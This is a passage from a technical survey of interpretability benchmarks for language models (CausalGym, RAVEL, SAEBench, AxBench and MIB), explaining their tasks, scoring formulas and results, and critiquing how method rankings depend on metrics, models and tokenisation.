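*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) contains 29 tasks on English grammar, 28 of them adapted from an earlier test suite called SyntaxGym. Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one grammatical feature. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

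Each method has to supply a single direction **a** in the residual stream that represents the feature, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. Arora and colleagues then change the first sentence's hidden vector **b** only along that direction, giving it the value from the second sentence's vector **s**:

new vector = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

The score is a log odds ratio:

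score = log [ (p(is) / p(are) before) × (p(are) / p(is) after) ]

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 5% before the intervention, a ratio of 12. Afterwards it gives "are" 30% and "is" 10%, a ratio of 3 in favour of "are". The score is the natural logarithm of 12 × 3, or about 3.6. This equals the fall in the logit difference between the two verbs, so a score of 0 means the intervention had no effect. For each layer, CausalGym takes the highest average score of any part of the sentence, then averages these scores over the layers.

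CausalGym compares seven methods. DAS learns the direction that best produces the second sentence's answer. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell singular from plural subjects by their hidden vectors. Difference-in-means subtracts the average vector of one class from that of the other, and LDA (linear discriminant analysis) also adjusts this difference for how the vectors vary. PCA (principal component analysis) and k-means clustering use no labels, and a random direction serves as a baseline.

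The models were nine sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. Averaged over the 29 tasks, the methods ranked the same at every size, from best to worst: DAS, the probe, difference-in-means, k-means, PCA, LDA and the random direction.

The scores themselves changed a lot with model size. DAS scored 3.94 in the smallest model and 10.74 in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the probe scored 3.66. Comparing DAS in the smallest model with the probe in the larger one would make them look about equally good, although DAS scored roughly three times as high as the probe in both models.

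DAS has an advantage over the other methods because it trains on the model's output. It may find a direction that forces the right answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Arora and colleagues found that DAS produced an effect even in a Pythia model with untrained weights, which can't have learned any grammar. To correct for this, they made control tasks with arbitrary answers, for example by replacing "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give". A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

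| Pythia model | DAS, score | Probe, score | Difference-in-means, score | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference-in-means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
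| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

On selectivity, the order does change with size. DAS ranks first in models up to 70M parameters, second from 160M to 1B, and third from 1.4B. The probe's rise to first place is weak evidence of this change because, from 160M upwards, Arora and colleagues trained two probes with different settings and reported the better one. They did not do this for difference-in-means, which still overtook DAS at 1.4B. So even within one model family, a ranking from small models may not hold in larger ones, depending on the score used.

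The methods disagreed less about which words and layers mattered most. In case studies of two grammatical tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS and the probe largely agreed, although DAS found larger effects.

Arora and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they say the ranking of methods might change with different training data. They also tested only English grammar and only methods that return a single direction. The smallest model averaged 62% accuracy on the tasks, where guessing gives 50%, so we can learn little from its scores about how a model does grammar.

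### RAVEL: changing one fact and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can separate several facts about the same thing. For example, a method might identify part of the hidden vector for "Paris" as the part that holds the continent. To test this, a researcher replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now put Paris in Asia but still give the right country and language.

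| Prompt | Normal answer | Only the continent replaced | Whole vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Paris is in the country of | France | France | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |

A method can do well on the first row either by finding the continent or by replacing everything about Paris. If researchers scored only that row, copying the entire vector would be the best strategy, even though it wouldn't show where the model stores the continent.

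Huang and colleagues therefore use two measures. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second entity's value. Iso (short for isolation) is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays correct. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The benchmark covers five types of entity.

| Entity | Number | Attributes |
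|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

All the results come from Llama2-7B. Huang and colleagues generally kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. They searched all 32 layers at the last token of the entity's name and reported the best result for each method. They ran one test on new entities and another on new prompt wordings.

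| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Activations | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Activations | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over single neurons | Interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Mask, multi-task | Interventions | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
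| DAS, multi-task (MDAS) | Interventions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Ordinary DAS trains only to change the target attribute. MDAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also trains to leave the other attributes unchanged. MDAS therefore trains on both halves of the score, DAS on one half, and the SAE on neither. The comparison is a fair way to find the best method for this purpose, but it doesn't test which method would do best under a different score.

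The average is flawed because it would give 50% to an intervention that changes nothing, which has a Cause of 0 and, if the model answers every prompt correctly, an Iso of 100%. The SAE scored less than 50%. Two methods that score 50% could therefore be failing in opposite ways, which only the separate figures for Cause and Iso would show.

Nobody knows the highest possible score either. A city's country determines its continent, so a model might not store the two separately. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, which suggests the cause lies in the model. This is another reason to compare methods within one model, where the same unknown limit applies to all of them.

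The probe and the single-neuron mask swap places between the two tests, but the gap on the second test is only about 1 point. More importantly, Huang and colleagues say that other models might favour other methods, and they advise researchers to run RAVEL again on each new model. They also searched only one token position, so they did not test any method's ability to combine several positions.

Later results suggest that the SAE's low score came partly from how RAVEL used it. RAVEL trained SAEs with 16,384 features and picked features with a classifier. A newer version of the test instead trains a mask to choose which SAE features to swap. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features scored 0.706 on this version, up from 0.486. The model, the SAE and the selection method all differ, so the rise doesn't show how much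 each contributed, but "SAE" is clearly an incomplete description of a method. Mueller and colleagues also reuse RAVEL in *MIB*.

### SAEBench: one kind of method, eight scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the newer version of the RAVEL test in *SAEBench*, which compares SAEs with one another. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. L0, the average number of features active at once, ranged from 20 to 1,000, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

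Researchers usually judged new SAE designs by how well they rebuilt activations at a given L0. A common measure of the rebuilding is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. If H is 2.5, H* is 2.9 and H₀ is 12.5, loss recovered is (2.9 − 12.5)/(2.5 − 12.5), or 0.96. The ratio has the same form as the faithfulness of a circuit.

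Karvonen and colleagues added seven measures that depend more on what the features stand for.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a feature predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to classify texts by a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a feature for a general concept fails on some of its cases |
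| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one attribute and leaves others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue, such as gender when it should detect profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms the classifier for that class only |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

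Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. In an extreme example from Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every vector perfectly using one active feature per vector, but this would explain nothing about how the model represents concepts.

Feature absorption is a more realistic case. For a text about a pig, an SAE could activate one feature for "mammal" and another for "pig". It can instead activate only one, by building the "mammal" part into the "pig" feature and leaving the "mammal" feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good and the SAE is sparser, so the usual score improves and training rewards the change. But the "mammal" feature now misses pigs, so it is less useful to anyone who wants to find or remove mentions of mammals.

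The results fit this explanation. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven designs. (A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of features, and the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activation, which encourages it to keep general features.) Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at the usual values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues put their advantage on SCR and absorption at 30–40%.

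As the SAEs gained features, their scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design and SCR fell in most. In Matryoshka SAEs, absorption worsened only slightly and SCR generally rose.

These results are evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other measures. They are weaker evidence that any of those measures predicts practical success. Unlearning is the task closest to a practical use, but only one of the available test sets was usable because Gemma-2-2B had too little of the knowledge the others test. Karvonen and colleagues also report that methods without SAEs beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

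The results also depended on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma. If they are right, the Pythia result reflects the model's limits and is only weak evidence about SAE designs.

### Which SAEBench scores survive an audit?

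In 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's co-creators, audited six of its scores, including one added later. He first ran the same SAE through each test five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the runs was noise. He then used this noise to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be to distinguish the SAEs reliably from one run of each.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable gap |
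|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score. In RAVEL, Cause is noisy but its average with Iso is very stable, which can only happen if Iso falls by about as much as Cause rises. The seed seems to affect how aggressive the intervention is, but this effect is not visible in the average.

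A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, to check how well each SAE had found them. Better SAEs generally scored higher on sparse probing. With 10 features removed, TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. For SCR, that correlation was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 removed, 11 of the trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than a perfect one made from the true features.

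SCR and TPP also gave strange results on real SAEs. When he removed 500 features, both scores fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. He recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

His advice matters for the Matryoshka result because SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which that design led. The other three are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin didn't audit absorption, and the original one-feature probing score can't separate close competitors. Matryoshka's lead is therefore narrower than it looked in 2025, though the audit doesn't reverse it. In the artificial test, SCR tracked quality at one setting for the number of features removed and failed at others. Karvonen and colleagues focused on removing 20 features, which falls between the setting where it worked and those where it failed.

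SAEBench may not show which of several slightly different designs is best. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-feature sparse probing and SCR with 10 features, a different version scored best in each round of training. Training each version only once would have given a ranking that depended mostly on the random seed.

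The audit's training experiments used only Gemma-2-2B, and its artificial activations may differ from real ones in ways that affect the scores. Across variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

### AxBench: adding prompting to the comparison

SAEBench mainly shows which SAE is best, and the best SAE may still be worse than a simpler tool. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other interpretability methods and with ordinary ways of controlling a model, such as prompting. It uses two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it samples 500 concepts from a public list of descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and 72 of them went into that concept's training set, along with 72 texts that don't contain it.

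The benchmark has two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. The score is AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks texts with the concept above texts without it. Some test texts are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense.

In steering, a method has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. GPT-4o-mini rates the answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). Wu and colleagues combine the ratings with the harmonic mean:

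score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The harmonic mean is low when one rating is much lower than the others, and a single rating of 0 makes it 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that mentions the concept fluently but ignores the instruction has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Most interpretability methods steer by adding a direction to the hidden vector, and adding too much of it can ruin the answer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 steering strengths on half of the ten instructions and used the best one to score the method on the other half.

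The table shows the average detection score over all four layers and the average steering score over the two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (learned edits to hidden vectors) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (small learned changes to the weights) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, learned for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
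| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high as difference-in-means at steering, but lower than prompting, which takes one sentence and no access to the model's internals. It would look like a clear success if the comparison included only interpretability methods. The word-count classifier also doesn't use the model's internals, yet it detects concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, so a high detection score on these texts is little evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

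A prompting baseline tests whether a method is useful for control, but not whether an explanation is correct, because prompting explains nothing about the model's internals. Someone who only wants text about the Golden Gate Bridge should use a prompt, but finding out whether a certain feature makes the model write about the bridge still requires intervening on that feature.

The ranking of methods depends on the task. In all four layers, the linear probe beats the SAE by a wide margin on detection, but the SAE beats the probe on steering. Both tasks use the same models and concepts, so the reversal comes from the difference in task. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may not produce the concept when a researcher adds it to the model's activations.

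Model size, by contrast, affected the gaps between methods more than their order. When scores were averaged over each model's two layers, the steering methods tested in both models ranked in the same order. But prompting and LoReFT were nearly tied in the smaller model, while prompting led by 0.30 in the larger one. On detection, ReFT-r1 scored highest in three of the four layers but came third on average because it did badly in the other.

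The results in *AxBench* also conflict with those in *CausalGym*. In *CausalGym*, the probe's direction changed the output more than the difference-in-means direction did in all nine Pythia models, but in *AxBench*, difference-in-means steered better than the probe in all four Gemma layers tested. The studies used different models, tasks and interventions (*CausalGym* swapped a value along the direction, while *AxBench* added the direction), so it isn't clear which of these differences matters. Either result alone would have suggested a general rule about the two methods.

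### How SAE researchers replied

Wu and colleagues suggest that the low SAE scores may come from inaccurate feature descriptions. An automated system wrote these descriptions, and it often describes features in terms of single words and misses more abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, the researcher steers with the wrong feature.

This seems to be most of the problem for detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a feature for each concept, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Its steering score didn't improve, but they had chosen the features that best detected the concepts, and the probe's results show that good detection can be of little help with steering.

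Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied with a different way of choosing and labelling features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that are active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches. They also discarded features with little effect on the model's output, using a score from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that SAEs are good for steering if the right features are used.

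With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, a large improvement on the SAE's original score of 0.17. Prompting was still better overall, though the SAE had closed most of the gap on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their procedure on one layer, and the result also held in a layer they had not used for tuning.

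Their explanation for the difference, that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, is only partly convincing, because *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. The labels are a better explanation. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original descriptions, so the new concepts were probably easier for every method. But the labels can't explain the whole difference, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions.

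The two studies also answer different questions. Wu and colleagues start from a list of concepts and test how well each method can steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen search for SAE features that match some tag well, then test those. Their result shows that some SAE features are good for steering and that researchers can find them with labelled data, but not that an SAE has a good feature for a concept that somebody needs. When they steered with 100 random features and the features' original descriptions, they got low scores similar to those in *AxBench*, so the *AxBench* result appears to be repeatable.

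Other SAE researchers accepted the criticism. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority after negative results of its own. Chanin, who summarises that report, notes that its findings match those of *AxBench* and of a study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues in which plain classifiers beat SAE-based ones. He treats these failures as a reason to build better SAEs and better tests for them.

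As of 2026, prompting still ranks first for steering the Gemma-2 models, but researchers dispute whether SAEs rank below LoRA and ReFT-r1. They could settle this by fixing a list of concepts before looking at any SAE, giving every method the same labelled texts, and choosing SAE features by their effect on the output.

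## MIB: the choice of tasks and models

CausalGym, RAVEL, SAEBench and AxBench compare methods that find concepts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) compares both methods that find concepts and methods that find circuits. It has a separate track for each kind, and the two tracks share most of their tasks and models. Building MIB required deciding which behaviours to include, which models to test them in, and which combinations of task and model were worth scoring.

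### Two familiar tasks and two unfamiliar ones

Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) dataset. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because interpretability researchers have studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because they have studied these less. They also wanted the tasks to vary in reasoning type, difficulty and answer format.

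The dataset sizes below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition based on MIB. The subtraction and science examples are invented.

| Task | Example | Answer | Training items | Validation items | Items in each of two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
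| Addition | What is the sum of 13 and 25? | 38 | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | What is 25 minus 13? | 12 | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | A box is brown. What color is a box? (Options A to D: gray, black, white, brown) | D | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | Which material conducts electricity best? (Options A to D: wood, copper, glass, rubber) | B | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| ARC, hard | Same format, harder questions | A letter | 1,119 | 299 | 586 |

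Researchers can check a new result on a well-studied task against earlier ones, such as the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. But methods tested on such a task from the start, such as EAP and EAP-IG, may suit it unusually well. Arad and colleagues add that IOI became popular because even small models do it well, so its popularity doesn't show that it is typical of what language models do.

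MCQA and ARC work well as a pair because in both, the model must answer with the letter of one of four options. The MCQA prompt states the answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge and only has to match the answer to its letter. ARC also requires some knowledge of science. If a method does well on MCQA but badly on ARC in the same model, the multiple-choice format alone can't be the reason. MIB scores the easy and hard ARC questions separately because models are much less accurate on the hard ones.

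MCQA is by far the smallest dataset, with 260 items. Only 110 of these are for training, so methods that learn many parameters, such as DAS, are at some risk of overfitting. Each test set has only 50 items, which also makes scores less certain. If an intervention works on 90% of prompts, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 4 percentage points with 50 prompts and 1 point with 1,000. A small lead on MCQA is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead on IOI.

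Only the concept track uses a fifth task, which is not included in the count of four. It is a part of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities, and it has 100,000 training items.

### Four language models and a fifth with a known circuit

The four language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where B stands for billions of parameters. According to Arad and colleagues, they vary in size, family, capability and prominence in mechanistic interpretability. GPT-2 Small is the obvious choice for prominence. Llama is almost 70 times its size and can do tasks that GPT-2 Small can't. All four are base models, trained to continue text but not tuned to follow instructions.

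MIB's four models come from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta, so a method that wins on all four is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one family. But if methods rank differently on Qwen and Llama, MIB can't show whether the cause is size, training data or architecture, because all three differ. CausalGym avoids this problem by using nine models from one family, Pythia, so its results may depend on peculiarities of that family.

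*MIB* reports five models in its abstract. The fifth is the small IOI model with a known circuit, which Mueller and colleagues trained by InterpBench's method. On their project page, they confirm this and explain that they added it only to the circuit track, because nobody knows the highest or lowest faithfulness a circuit can have in an ordinary model.

### The model must be able to do the task

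Mueller and colleagues measured how accurately each model does each task before deciding which combinations to use. GPT-2 Small scored 0.92 on IOI and 0.06 on MCQA. Guessing among the four letters at random would give 0.25, so GPT-2 Small probably continues most MCQA prompts with something other than an option letter.

Arad and colleagues say that both MIB and their competition focus on task-model combinations that reach a cut-off of 75% accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B on IOI seems to break this rule. Both MIB and the competition include it, although its accuracy is only 71%, well below that of the much smaller GPT-2 Small.

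The scoring method probably explains the exception. For the figure of 0.71, an answer is correct only if the model generates it. Ranked-choice scoring compares only the candidate answers. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 Small this way, counting it as correct when it ranked "Mary" above "John".

That standard probably explains part of the 7-point gap between their GPT-2 Small score and MIB's. Llama would need to gain only 4 points to reach the threshold. Ranked-choice scoring is also closer to the circuit track's metric, the logit difference between two answers.

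However, 75% is easier to reach under ranked-choice scoring, because guessing between two names gives 50%. Researchers who apply one threshold to several tasks should use the same kind of scoring throughout, or at least report the score that guessing would give.

### Why tokenisation matters for arithmetic

Gemma and Qwen are missing from arithmetic in the circuit track for a different reason. They use a separate token for each digit, while Llama treats a number of up to three digits as one token.

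Suppose the original prompt asks for 13 + 25, which is 38, and the counterfactual prompt asks for 13 + 22, which is 35. In Llama, the logit difference is the logit of the token "38" minus the logit of the token "35". In Gemma, both answers start with the token "3", so the logit difference at the first step is the logit of "3" minus itself, which is zero for any circuit. The faithfulness ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined.

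A counterfactual with the answer 61 would avoid the zero, because the two answers would start with different digits, "3" and "6". But Gemma's score would then cover only the tens digit, so a circuit could score well without the components that compute the 8. That score would not be comparable with one from Llama, which produces the whole number at once.

Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem on IOI by using only names that are a single token in all the models. They could not do the same for addition without changing the task a lot. For example, if they had kept only sums with one-digit answers, the model would never have to carry a one.

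The concept track does include Gemma on addition. The track's score is the share of interventions after which the model outputs the expected answer, which can be more than one token long.

### From 24 possible pairs to 12

MIB has six tasks if we count addition and subtraction as separate tasks, and likewise easy and hard ARC. With four language models, that makes 24 possible task-model pairs. The table shows which of these pairs the circuit track includes.

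| Model | IOI | Addition | Subtraction | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Pairs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Yes (0.92) | Low accuracy (0.00) | Low accuracy | Low accuracy (0.06) | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Yes | Tokens | Tokens | Yes | Low accuracy | Low accuracy | 2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Yes | Tokens | Tokens | Yes | Yes | Low accuracy | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes (0.71) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |

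MIB excludes five task-model pairs because GPT-2 Small's accuracy is too low, and presumably excludes the three missing ARC pairs for Qwen and Gemma for the same reason. It excludes four more because of tokenisation, which leaves 12. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 12 pairs, leaving out the known-circuit model. Arad and colleagues average the addition and subtraction scores, so their results have 11 columns for ordinary language models.

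Half of the 12 task-model pairs use Llama, and only one uses GPT-2 Small. A plain average over the pairs therefore gives Llama six times as much weight as GPT-2 Small, although a reader might assume from the list of models that all four count equally. The average also gives IOI, which has four pairs, twice as much weight as arithmetic, which has two.

The gaps also limit how well MIB can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. IOI is the only task tested on all four models, and Llama is the only model tested on all six tasks. If a method does badly on addition in Llama, for instance, the circuit track can't show whether it would do badly on addition in another model.

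### One fixed counterfactual for each prompt

MIB provides a counterfactual input for every prompt in every split of the data. These pairs are fixed across methods, so no method gets easier pairs by chance.

The type of counterfactual matters even more than the draw. The MCQA question about the brown box, whose right answer is D, and two invented counterfactuals illustrate this.

| Change to the prompt | Right answer on the changed prompt | What differs between the two runs |
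|---|---|---|
| Swap the options "black" and "brown" | B | The position of "brown" in the list |
| Label the options W, X, Y and Z | Z | The letter beside each option |

When the options are swapped, a component that encodes "the right option is fourth" has a different activation on the counterfactual prompt. Patching it would change the answer, so the circuit has to include it. With the new labels, "brown" is still fourth, so the component's activation is about the same in both runs and the circuit can leave it out.

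Fixing the pairing makes scores comparable, but they then depend on the chosen counterfactuals. The concept track reduces this dependence by averaging results over several sets of counterfactuals.

### What the four splits are for

MIB divides each of its four shared tasks into four sets of prompts. Researchers find circuits or concepts on the training set and tune their methods on the validation set. They can check their results on the public test set as often as they like. Only the organisers have access to the private test set, which they use to score what researchers upload.

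A second, private test set is necessary because repeated checks against a public one can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a method on MCQA, each with a true success rate of 90%, and chance affects each version independently. The best version would score about 97% on average on 50 public test questions, but only about 90% on the private ones.

For IOI, the private set also contains names and objects that do not appear in the public test set or the training data. A good score on it is evidence that the result holds for new words as well as new sentences. Addition may be a weaker test of whether results hold for new items. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but the four sets contain 41,320 addition items, so many sums must occur more than once. Some sums in the test set could also be in the training data, unless the organisers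 prevented this overlap.

The private set protects against tuning to the test prompts. Researchers can still design a method for these particular tasks and models, since both are public.

### How the leaderboard works

To enter the circuit track, researchers upload either an importance score for every component or edge, or nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the model. For the concept track, they upload a featurizer, its inverse and the coordinates that hold the concept. The organisers run the tests and apply the same ablation and scoring formula to every entry.

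Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to the 2025 competition, and one team submitted two concept-finding methods. Many entries covered only some of the task-model pairs. One group of methods, which combined the scores of several existing methods, has results for IOI in GPT-2 Small and Qwen and for MCQA in Qwen, but none for Gemma or Llama. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, and they warn that a missing result doesn't necessarily mean a method needs too much compute, because a team may have run out of memory or time before the deadline.

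These gaps make average scores misleading. An entry by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, which changes how EAP-IG builds a circuit from its edge scores, covers nine of the 11 columns, while the original EAP-IG covers all 11. The table compares their average CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes (higher is better).

| Columns used for the average | Nikankin and colleagues' entry | Original EAP-IG | Difference |
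|---|---|---|---|
| All columns available for each method | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| The nine columns that both cover | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.06 |

About two thirds of the apparent lead comes from two ARC columns on which EAP-IG has below-average scores and the other entry has none.

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. As of September 2026, the top method in the circuit track was Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), according to Arora and colleagues, who developed it. MAttr uses gradient descent to learn one ranking of a model's parts that works at many circuit sizes. Its average score on the private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method.

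MAttr also beat the runner-up on every task-model combination, by between 46% and 343%, so its lead over that method doesn't depend on Llama's extra weight. But its average of 5.6 is far above 1, the value for a circuit that matches the full model. Its circuits must often favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does, which is a flaw if the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour.

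## MIB: comparing methods that find circuits

Mueller and colleagues score circuits in MIB with two metrics, one for each of the two ways researchers use the word "faithfulness". The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit promotes the right answer, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely it matches the full model's behaviour. If a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, it scores better on CPR but worse on CMD.

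### How CPR and CMD work

Both scores use the faithfulness ratio f, which is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model. A method ranks the model's edges, so it gives a circuit C_k for any proportion k of edges that a researcher wants to keep. Plotting f against k gives a curve, and the scores are two areas on that plot:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. The scores cover all circuit sizes, so nobody has to choose a cut-off that might favour one method.

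Computing the integrals exactly would require infinitely many circuits, so Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines. In the invented curve below, which has fewer points, f is 0 with no edges, 0.5 with 10%, 1.0 with 20%, 1.6 with 50% and 1.0 with all of them.

| Share of edges | Width | Average f | Added to CPR | Average distance from 1 | Added to CMD |
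|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 10–20% | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 20–50% | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.390 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.650 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.14 | | 0.34 |

A second curve that reaches 1.0 at 20% and stays there has a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0.10. The first curve scores better on CPR, and the second scores better on CMD.

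For any curve, CMD equals 1 − CPR plus twice the area above the line f = 1. In the example, that area is 0.24, so CMD is 1 − 1.14 + 0.48 = 0.34. If no curve rose above 1, that area would be zero and the two scores would rank methods in the same order.

The published CPR and CMD values don't fit this formula because they come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, which seem to promote the right answer. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, which include edges that work against the right answer. That is why EAP-IG-inputs can have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. If both values came from the same circuits, a CMD of 0.03 would mean a CPR between about 0.97 and 1.03.

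### Large circuits supply most of the area

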